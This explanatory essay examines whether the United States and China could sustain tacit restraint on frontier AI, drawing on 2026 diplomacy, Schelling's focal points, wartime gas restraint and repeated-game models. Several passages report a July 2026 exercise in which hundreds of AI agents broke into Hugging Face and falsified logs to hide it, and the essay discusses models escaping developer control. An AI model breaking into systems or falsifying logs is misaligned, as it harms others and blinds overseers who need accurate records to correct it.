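# Tacit restraint and unwritten norms between the United States and China on frontier AI

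## The United States, China and frontier AI at the end of 2026

States sometimes forgo a weapon or practice even without a treaty, because each expects its rival to do the same. This is called tacit restraint, and its best-known cases come from the Cold War. The idea has come up again with artificial intelligence. The United States and China lead the field and distrust each other, and by the start of December 2026 they had not agreed to any text limiting what either may build.

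Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model in January may look ordinary by December. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and search a company's network for weak points, unlike programs that do one job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. A developer can train the model to refuse some requests, but this usually does not remove the underlying skill.

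Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run these models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output fits a huge body of text and other examples. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Compute is also the physical ingredient in AI development, and chips are shipped across borders, which partly explains why Washington and Beijing argue so much about them.

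Few countries have companies that can raise the money, hire the engineers and get the hardware needed to develop frontier AI. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Nvidia, which designs the chips that most developers want. China has a very large pool of engineers, a government that treats AI as a national priority, and laboratories such as Moonshot AI, which released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

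Estimates of the American lead in AI vary by source and by measure. In April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, put the lead at three to six months, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. He sees a much wider gap on chips, and told CNBC in November that China was probably "many years behind", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation, VOA reported.

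### The dangers on the table

The two governments' statements are most alike on loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Xi Jinping has said that AI must stay "always under human control". Donald Trump, who insists on "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", told reporters on 20 November that the problem was that "it may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Both men had a recent example from July, when, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

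The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party probably believes it has its own laboratories under control. On this account, the party would instead fear that an American company, under pressure from investors, could rush out a model that causes nationwide chaos in China. This is a guess about the party's thinking, but it is plausible and fits what Xi says in public.

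Cyberattacks are the danger Washington raises most often. Before the September talks, American officials wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed attacks and suggested that laboratories in both countries police themselves and share information. By November, Bessent was calling Chinese models "dangerous" and linking them to attacks already under way.

Officials have said less about biological weapons in private hands. The Center for American Progress lists them among the risks, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In late August Bessent spoke of guardrails to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". In September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, spoke of preventing "abuse and misuse". Both phrases would cover a small group that wants to make a pathogen, but neither refers specifically to biological weapons.

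### Four things a state could hold back from

"Restraint on AI" can mean at least four policies, with very different costs.

- Not building a capability. A state would decide that no model of its own should be able to do a certain thing, such as design a pathogen or carry out AI research without people. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had something like this in mind when they signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say how.
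- Not training beyond some level. This could be a ceiling on the compute that goes into one model, or a halt to new training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after the July incidents and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Those were companies acting on their own account, and neither adopted a formal pause.
- Not releasing a model. The developer finishes the model and keeps it from the public, or from most of it. Washington has done this to its own firms: it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to accept a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese laboratories tend to publish open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone can download. Nobody can recall those afterwards.
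- Not using a model for a military purpose, for instance by leaving the decision to launch an attack to people. Bessent says that Trump and Xi reached an oral understanding of this sort in November.

A state can restrict the release, military use or training of AI models without restricting the other two. Blocking a release while training continues at full speed helps prevent criminal misuse but does very little about loss of control, since a model can escape its developers before any customer sees it. The July break-in involved models under internal testing. Military restraint also leaves the race unchanged, and Bessent said the understanding on human involvement would not affect the competition for supremacy. A ceiling on training would hurt most, because it would directly affect a country's lead.

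### The official talks of 2026

Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). He and Xi agreed to launch intergovernmental talks on AI. Bessent told CNBC that month that the two sides were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. He did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and he expected to write in American "best practices" and "values" and then take them to the rest of the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Beijing seems unlikely to accept that description of the talks.

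According to Reuters' sources, cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the first round was to take place in September, before Xi's return visit, and would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under this administration. Early that month, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions: Washington should separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition and prove that any rules also bind American companies.

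Xi met Trump in Washington in the last week of September. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for SI incidents (fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's State Council published nearly the same sentences a day later but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference in name matters little, because both governments promised to exchange views and report accidents without promising any limits.

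The incident channel is the more concrete half, but it still needs much work. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and find technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. A working channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not restrain the work that produces the accidents.

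Beijing showed measured enthusiasm. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but upheld the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, went a little further on 23 October. He said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well together, and he wanted them to discuss rules that could apply globally, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

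The presidents met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules again. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both took a strong interest in SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he replied that they "didn't get into the definition". HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, drawing on Reuters, reports the same exchange. Some reports overstate what happened. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), for example, presents the remark as an agreement on a set of safety measures.

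The Chinese account gives the claim no more support. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the foreign ministry said that Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and Trump called for cooperation, but its account included no specific mechanism. Trump told reporters the next day that the two of them were "going to do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ noted that the White House gave no content, date or method for this plan. At most, Shenzhen showed that both presidents think guardrails are a good idea.

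That day they released a written declaration with Vladimir Putin that promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But the understanding on human control of military AI appears in none of the written statements from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

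Relations have soured somewhat since. On 30 November three US agencies warned American firms of growing risks in China, and the Chinese commerce ministry called the warning a smear, the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The two leaders' next chance to meet is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists new technologies among the summit's main themes, along with deregulation and energy security.

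### Why neither side has agreed to slow down

Neither government has agreed to slow frontier AI development. The United States has two separate reasons, with different implications.

Trump resists restraint because of what the winner of the AI race stands to gain. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Afterwards he told Fox News that he could accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times. He also told reporters that whoever wins SI wins. On this view, Chinese restraint would give the United States no reason to hold back, because it would make the race easier to win.

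Bessent's argument against a pause rests on a prediction about China that could be wrong. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress said that Chinese cooperation might or might not change the American calculation. Much depends on whether Bessent or Trump speaks for American policy, and the evidence from November suggests it is Trump. Bessent himself said that month that the United States "must stay ahead".

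Beijing has not explicitly refused to slow frontier AI development. Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called on AI companies to do so. Guo responded on Monday that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper sound governance, as quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security, which makes the sharp reply easier to understand. When a reporter asked again on Tuesday, Guo said that China gives equal weight to development and security, that safeguards against loss of control need strengthening promptly, and that no single country or enterprise could find the solution alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice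 of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before, but did not say whether China would slow down.

The chip dispute probably explains some of that reserve. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026) reported that on 1 December the Chinese commerce ministry described the American rules on advanced chips and on renting computing power abroad as an attempt to suppress China's AI development. A government that believes this has reason to see an American call for a slowdown as another attempt to keep it behind.

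The US and Chinese governments both say they fear losing control of AI, and both have told their own companies to be careful with it. But no written agreement between them limits what either may build, train, release or use in war.

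## What makes a restraint tacit

Washington and Beijing have no written limit on frontier AI, so any restraint between them would have to rest on conduct. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), the classic account of how rivals manage this, the economist Thomas Schelling defined tacit bargaining as bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible. His examples include limited war, drivers jockeying in a traffic jam and neighbours who do not speak. Rivals use tacit bargaining when one of them cannot or will not negotiate, or when neither would trust the other to keep an explicit deal.

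In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, the political scientists Downs and Rocke (1987) say that a state bargains tacitly when it tries to shape a rival's policy through its own behaviour rather than through diplomatic exchange. They call this bargaining rather than coercion because the state wants an outcome that requires some joint, voluntary behaviour. One of their examples is a country at war that forgoes chemical weapons in the hope that its enemy will do the same.

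States rarely bargain in a purely tacit or purely formal way, and Downs and Rocke say that the theory of tacit bargaining matters more the more states rely on actions rather than negotiation. They cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that combined unilateral cuts with an explicit invitation to match them. The United States would send half its submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothball half its strategic bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks.

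### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose two rivals both refrain from building something. That fact alone does not reveal why, and there are at least four possible reasons.

The United States and China may have a tacit bargain, in which each holds back because it expects the other to, though neither has stated the terms. Their restraint may also be a coincidence. If an AI system costs too much and does too little, each state will forgo it whatever the other does. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) warned against counting such cases as cooperation, since each side may just be making its own best choice. In real tacit cooperation, one side takes a chance because it expects the other to take an equivalent chance, and both end up better off. The full article, reprinted in the reader *International Law and International Relations*, identifies mutual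 reliance and the possibility of betrayal and regret as the marks of cooperation. A government that holds back only for its own reasons isn't relying on the other, so it would have no reason to feel betrayed if the other stopped.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and it involves more than the two rivals. A state may keep a norm because it thinks breaking it would be wrong or because third countries would protest, even if its rival has stopped keeping it. Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, measures a norm's strength by how clear it is, how long it has lasted and survived violations, and how widely states accept it. He warns that norms are so numerous that a scholar can nearly always find one to "explain" an outcome afterwards, so he recommends judging a norm's strength before looking at what states did.

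The last possibility is an informal understanding in words, such as a joint communiqué, an exchange of notes or an oral promise. According to Lipson, states choose these over treaties to avoid a formal and visible pledge, skip ratification, keep the freedom to renegotiate, or reach a deal fast. Informal agreements are easier to drop than treaties, but they can still matter a great deal, as when one ended the Cuban missile crisis. The oral understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November is of this kind, and Lipson notes that oral bargains are easier to disclaim or to recast on favourable terms later.

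These categories can overlap. A bargain that lasts for decades may become a norm, and even customary law. The theory is also less well established than its age suggests. Koremenos (2014) knew of no systematic test of the claims by Lipson, or by Downs and Rocke, about when states do best to leave cooperation informal.

### A test in three questions

Three questions help to separate a tacit bargain from its lookalikes.

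1. Could the side have done otherwise? A state without the means is not holding back. Stockpiles, factories and trained people are the evidence to look for.
2. Does its restraint depend on the rival's? The best evidence is a conditional promise, an internal record, or a past case in which one side stopped holding back when the other did.
3. Would a breach be noticed and answered? Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, in extracts that a blog published as Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), is blunt about this. Nothing enforces a tacit understanding except the threat of reciprocity, retaliation or the collapse of all restraint.

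Restraint is a tacit bargain only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Coincidental restraint fails the question about dependence, because neither side's restraint depends on the other's. A norm may persist even when the answer to that question is no. An informal understanding can also meet all three conditions, so the only way to distinguish it from a tacit bargain is to look for evidence that the two sides put it into words.

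It takes care to judge whether one side's restraint depends on the other's. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) lists Germany's withdrawal of a saw-toothed bayonet during the First World War as a tacit understanding. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, Germany acted after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers caught with the weapon. Germany could have kept the bayonet, and the enemy had certainly noticed it, but the decision did not depend on the Allies giving up a weapon in return. Germany gave way to a threat, which is closer to what Downs and Rocke call coercion.

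### Poison gas in the Second World War

Gas is a much harder case. Before the First World War, the great powers had outlawed it only when it was delivered by projectiles, and Germany released its chlorine at Ypres from canisters. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war. In the Second World War, the main European powers did not use it against one another on the battlefield, though Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in its camps.

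Both sides in the Second World War could have used chemical weapons. Legro's most striking example is the Soviet Union in June 1941. It had chemical weapons, faced a devastating invasion and imminent defeat, and was scorching its own earth. A breach would also have been hard to hide, because the victims would have known they had been gassed, and the other side could have retaliated in kind.

It is hard to tell whether each side's restraint depended on the other's. Britain, France and the Soviet Union made their restraint explicitly conditional, declaring before they ratified the protocol that it would cease to bind if any country failed to comply. Schelling thought the protocol alone did not explain why neither side used gas. In his view, it gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, and fear of retaliation in kind made them keep it. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James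 Morrow that fits this account. Across 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare.

The first of two rival explanations is that soldiers were not interested in gas. Legro argues that armed forces put their money and thought into the ways of fighting that suit their culture and neglect the rest. If gas suited none of them, its non-use was mostly coincidence. CNAS points out that gas has military value, since even the threat of it makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim. That weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an army that had neglected gas for years might find it useless in a crisis, however much it wanted a weapon.

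The other explanation is that states obeyed a norm, but Legro's comparison fits it poorly. By his measures, the strongest pre-war norm was the one against sinking merchant ships without regard for the people aboard. Forty-eight states had accepted it, and when Italy broke it anonymously in 1937, during the Spanish civil war, other countries acted and the attacks stopped. Yet in the Second World War the submarine rules restrained states far less than the rules on gas, whose pre-war record was mixed. A norm may still have helped prevent the use of gas. The United States did not use it against Japan, and fear of a Japanese reply cannot be the reason, because Japan could not have replied in kind.

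The bombing of cities is the best comparison, because it involved the same enemies in the same war. Lamberth and Scharre say that Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities for fear of retaliation, and for a while both sides bombed only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin and Hitler launched the Blitz, ending the restraint. Fear of reprisal applied to bombs as well as gas, but a navigator's error could break the rule on bombing, while gas is much harder to use by accident.

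Most plausibly, the non-use of gas was a tacit bargain around a limit that a treaty had already set, and the soldiers' lack of enthusiasm made it easier to keep. The Soviet case fits this explanation worst, because a state that expects to lose everything has little to fear from retaliation. Something else probably held Moscow back as well.

### Why "none" is easier to settle on than "some"

Rivals who cannot discuss a limit still have to settle on the same one. Schelling studied this problem by setting puzzles for what he called an unscientific sample of people. In one, they had to meet a stranger in New York without either person being told where or when. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. Schelling suspected that the choice of station had something to do with his having sampled people in New Haven, Connecticut.

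Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for a conspicuous choice that each person expects the other to expect. It helps if the choice is unique. When people had to pick a meeting place without communicating, on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads all picked different ones. A focal point can also be unfair. If two parachutists must find each other and the only landmark is close to one of them, the other has to do most of the walking because they can't count on meeting anywhere else.

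Schelling saw the same logic in the Korean War of 1950–53. Both sides fought ferociously but observed limits. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River, which divides North Korea from Manchuria, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons. The other side did not bomb the port of Pusan or the American bases in Japan, and apart from fire from shore batteries, it did not attack American ships at sea. Rivers, coastlines and the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives made good limits because both sides could recognise them without explanation. A limit on the size of nuclear weapons would have been much harder to settle on.

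His argument about gas is the same. Each side could understand "no gas" without guessing, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. An army might use gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of those rules might have been fairer than a total ban, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind, and a wrong first guess could have ended the chance of any limit.

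A limit that is only a matter of degree is also weak because nobody has a reason to stop there. Schelling's example is a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent. If he falls back to 50 he can hold firm, but if he falls back to 49 the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. Similarly, once an army has used ten nuclear weapons, there is no obvious reason for it to stop at ten.

None of this makes restraint likely. Schelling claimed only to show where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement, and he did not estimate the chance of reaching one. Even a clear line may not hold when one side is losing. He thought, for example, that China entered the Korean War mainly because it needed to stop the United States from conquering the whole peninsula.

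The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) goes further and says that Schelling's approach led him to "dead wrong" conclusions. On its account, he believed that an enemy would correctly read messages sent by force. If American bombs destroyed a quarter of Hanoi and spared the rest, North Vietnam should have understood both the threat and the offer to stop. The blog argues that both the message and the recipient are ambiguous. This is a serious problem for graded violence, where the enemy has to work out what a given amount of force means. It matters less when a state leaves a whole category of weapon alone, although a rival may still mistake restraint for weakness.

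Tacit limits have to be simple, because two sides that rely on conduct alone cannot spell out detailed rules. Complicated limits can work if negotiators write them down. Lamberth and Scharre note that the United States and the Soviet Union complied with arms treaties that had very complex rules, but those treaties had only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime, not what it used in war.

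### How clear the candidate lines for AI are

"No AI" would not work as a line. Lamberth and Scharre say it lacks the clarity of "no gas" because people disagree about which technologies count as AI, and they compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "no industrialization". A usable line would have to specify one use of AI or one threshold. Three common candidates differ a good deal in clarity, which is separate from whether a rival could detect a breach.

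The clearest candidate for a tacit restraint is that no AI system should take part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The rule concerns a single decision, few states have such weapons, and the limit can be set at zero. But it is hard to say what counts as taking part. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, worry that armed forces may build AI into nuclear command and control in order to react faster in a crisis. Software that sorts satellite data for signs of an attack does not order a launch, but it affects what a president believes in the few minutes available to decide. A narrower rule that a person must give the order avoids this problem, but a person who approves whatever the machine recommends would satisfy it. Even so, both governments would recognise a machine that launches weapons without a human order as a breach.

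A ceiling on training compute is more precise and less conspicuous. Even if the number is exact, the two sides can lack a reason to choose it over one twice as large. Round numbers help a little. When Schelling asked 41 people to name a sum of money, which they would win if they all named the same one, 38 chose a power of ten. But the two sides would still have several powers of ten to choose from, each allowing ten times as much compute as the last.

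The ceiling would also allow developers to do more each year. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, after three years a developer could do under the same ceiling what had once taken sixteen times as much compute. The two sides would have to keep revising the number and agree on what it covers, for instance whether it includes the extra training that developers give a finished model. This requires explicit communication, so a compute ceiling is better suited to an informal written understanding than to a tacit bargain. The "none" version, no new training runs, is clear, but neither government is close to accepting it.

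"No AI research without human direction" is the least clear, because direction comes in degrees. A scientist might choose the question, design the experiment and let a model write the code, or she might only set a goal on Monday and read the results on Friday. There is no obvious boundary between the two, as the Yalu was in Korea. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would be clearer, but laboratories already use models to write code. The only other obvious line is the point at which a system designs and trains its successor with no person involved at any stage, and by then most of the danger the rule is meant to prevent would already have arrived.

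One government could clarify a vague line by announcing where it thinks the line is. Schelling argued that one side's statement may be enough to coordinate both. Kühn and Williams similarly recommend that the United States and China make joint or unilateral declarations about military behaviour, because Beijing will not accept verifiable limits on its nuclear forces. Such declarations suit a rule about who may order a launch better than a cap on compute, which limits capability.

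The side that announces first also gains an advantage. Schelling imagined a parachutist whose radio can send but not receive. He announces that he will wait where he is, so his partner has to do all the walking to meet him. If Washington published a compute ceiling that suited its own laboratories, Beijing would have good reason to ask which side was making the concessions.

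## How repeated dealings can sustain restraint

Even a clear line will not hold if each side gains by crossing it. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, which Oye (1985) describes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. The authorities hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get light sentences. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets a heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

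Two states choosing between holding back on AI and racing may face the same problem. The table shows one side's payoffs in a single round, and the rival's payoffs mirror them. The numbers come from Gan's 2026 model, which the next section discusses.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **This side races** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If its rival holds back, a government gets 2.5 by holding back too and 3.2 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by racing. Racing is better either way, so both governments race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both held back. Promising beforehand to hold back doesn't help, because a government that fully believed its rival's promise would still gain 0.7 by breaking its own.

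### Whether AI competition is this game

In a single round, only the order of the four payoffs matters, and changing that order changes the game. If each government thought racing alone was worth less than the 2.5 it would get from mutual restraint, because it might lose control of what it built, both would prefer mutual restraint and only distrust could make them race. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a rabbit instead.

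If both sides considered a race worse than being left behind, the game would be Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) leave Chicken out because they think it is too unstable to describe an arms race, in which both sides keep building. If a side prefers a race to mutual restraint, the game is Deadlock, and there is nothing to bargain about. Oye, following Harrison Wagner, advises considering Deadlock first whenever two states are in conflict, before asking why they missed a chance to cooperate.

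American statements fit more than one of these games. Bessent has said that the United States can't pause because China won't. That leaves open the possibility that both would pause together, so it fits either the prisoner's dilemma or Stag Hunt. Trump's view that whoever wins superintelligence wins sounds more like Deadlock, at least if he is confident of winning. Repetition can produce restraint only if both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race, and neither government's public statements establish whether it does.

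### What repetition changes

Now suppose the two sides play round after round without knowing when they will stop. Each holds back until the other races, then races in every round after that. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

Whether repeated dealings can sustain restraint depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a side values the next round relative to the present one. Oye notes that it can also include the risk that the game changes or ends. If a leader values next year at 0.95 of this year and sees a 70 per cent chance that the game will still be going, his discount factor is about 0.67 (0.95 × 0.70).

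Write δ for the discount factor. A side that always holds back gets 2.5 in every round, which is worth 2.5/(1 − δ) in total. A side that cheats gets 3.2 once and 1.0 in every round after that, which is worth 3.2 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

2.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.2 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2.5 ≥ 3.2 − 2.2δ, so the discount factor δ must be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 0.32. At δ = 0.5, for instance, restraint is worth 5.0 and cheating is worth 4.2.

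That threshold is low, and laboratory experiments also suggest that repetition favors cooperation. Oye reports that people cooperate substantially more when they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. But the threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from racing alone were 4.0 instead of 3.2, δ would have to be at least 0.5.

Restraint also depends on detecting cheating quickly. If cheating stays hidden for four rounds, the cheating side collects 3.2 four times before its rival responds. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.32, so δ must be at least 0.75. The leader with a discount factor of 0.67 would keep to a restraint that his rival could check immediately, but would break this one. If cheating stays hidden for eight rounds, the threshold rises to 0.87.

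Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a condition of the same form in continuous time. With the payoffs in the table, a bargain can hold only if the discount rate multiplied by the time it takes to detect and answer a cheat is at most about 1.15. A government that halves that time can therefore keep a bargain with a rival twice as impatient. Response time also determines the length of a "round". Downs and colleagues remark that if a state can respond to its opponent's move after a week, the right model is one game a week.

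Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the two sides are, because neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the rival is going to race regardless, the payoff in each round is 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for holding back. A high discount factor makes restraint possible but doesn't bring it about, and two governments already racing need a way to stop.

One side could hold back for two rounds to see whether the other follows. Suppose a willing rival would start holding back in the second round and continue. If the rival is unwilling, the first side returns to racing after losing 0.4 in each of the two rounds. With a discount factor of 0.75, the test is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is willing is at least about one in seven. The threshold is this low only because, in the table, being left behind is little worse than a mutual race. If the payoff for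 being left behind were 0, the chance would have to be at least one in three.

A standard objection to this argument is that cooperation unravels if both sides know which round is the last. Neither side has reason to hold back in that round, so neither has reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Oye thinks this matters little between states, because governments generally don't know when the last round will come.

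Oye takes a different condition more seriously, that no round should much change the payoffs of later rounds. Decisions about military budgets usually meet this condition, but a surprise attack doesn't. Building another data centre looks like a budget decision, whereas gaining a lead that the rival could never close would be more like a surprise attack. Oye also expects leaders in their final term to give less weight to the future. The US constitution bars Trump from a third term, while Xi faces no term limit.

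### What one misreading can do

Perceptions are "always significant and often decisive", according to *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*. Under the grim trigger they are decisive, since one false alarm starts a race that never ends. Tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, is milder. A side holds back in the first round and then copies its rival's last move. As Oye summarises Axelrod's argument, this reciprocity ties what a side does now to the benefits it can expect later. With the payoffs above, tit-for-tat deters cheating if the discount factor is at least about 0.37.

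Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. For example, both countries might be holding back when, in round 5, American analysts mistake an ordinary Chinese data centre for a secret training site.

- In round 6 the United States races in reply. China saw American restraint in round 5, so it holds back.
- In round 7 China copies the American race, while the United States copies China's restraint.
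- In round 8 they swap places again, and they keep swapping.

Neither country wanted to race, yet each now averages a payoff of 1.9 a round instead of 2.5. Another misreading may happen to end the feud, or it may lead both to race at once. If both sides sometimes misread each other and always retaliate, they spend only a quarter of their rounds in mutual restraint in the long run, however rare the mistakes are.

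Some generosity can limit such feuds. If each side lets one apparent breach in three pass, every exchange has a one-in-three chance of ending the feud, and a single misreading leads on average to two acts of retaliation instead of an endless series. But real cheating also sometimes goes unpunished, so the discount factor needed to deter it rises from 0.37 to about 0.55. If a side overlooked more than about 63 per cent of breaches, even the most patient rival would gain by cheating now and then.

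The other repair is contrition, in which a side that discovers it raced by mistake accepts its rival's retaliation without retaliating in turn. This ends the cycle after one retaliation, but it works only if the side discovers its mistake. The US–China channel for AI incidents could help, if the two governments ever get it working, because one could ask the other for an explanation before retaliating.

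Governments also have trouble practising reciprocity. Oye points out that they may disagree about what counts as a breach, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over détente. A government may also lack the control to answer in kind. Arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own, and it is easier to win domestic support for a fixed policy than for one that shifts with the rival's behaviour. In AI, the actions of private companies add to this problem. No government ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July, but if they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether to treat it as an American act.

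### Doubts about what kind of rival it is

A side may interpret its rival's every move correctly and still not know what the rival wants. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* considers rivals who differ in how ready they are to arm. A "normal" rival arms only if it is almost sure that its opponent will, while a "fairly tough" one does whatever it expects its opponent to do. In the model, even a tiny chance that the rival is a committed racer can make an arms race certain. Fairly tough rivals arm because they might be facing a committed racer, and milder types then arm because they might be facing a fairly tough one.

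*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment that paired participants for 13 rounds of a game in which each player earned money and could spend one Australian dollar a round on a weapon. The better-armed player could pay a further 1.50 to wipe out the other's earnings so far and nine-tenths of what the other would earn later. Weapons earned nothing and strikes cost money, so players who cared only about money should never have armed, but the participants did. When neither player could see the other's stock, they struck much less often but did not buy significantly fewer weapons. When one player started half a weapon ahead, strikes became far more common. A laboratory game with small sums is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that fear can start an arms race even when there is no prize to win.

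### Gestures in an arms race

Downs and colleagues compare unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways of slowing an arms race. Their examples come from nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war. One list they cite has eight, including those between Britain and France in 1840–66, Argentina and Chile, and the United States and the Soviet Union. They ask how well each approach works when states race for different reasons, and when uncertainty comes from deception, poor intelligence, misinterpretation or a state's weak control over its own forces.

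Even a well-meant unilateral step can have unpredictable effects. Suppose one side builds defences instead of missiles, and these make each of the rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective. The rival now needs about 10 per cent more weapons to do the same damage, which costs it about 10 per cent more. If it settles for 10 per cent less damage, it builds about as many weapons as before. If it settles for only 5 per cent less, it builds more, and if 15 per cent less, fewer. Downs and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, the rival could build either more weapons or fewer.

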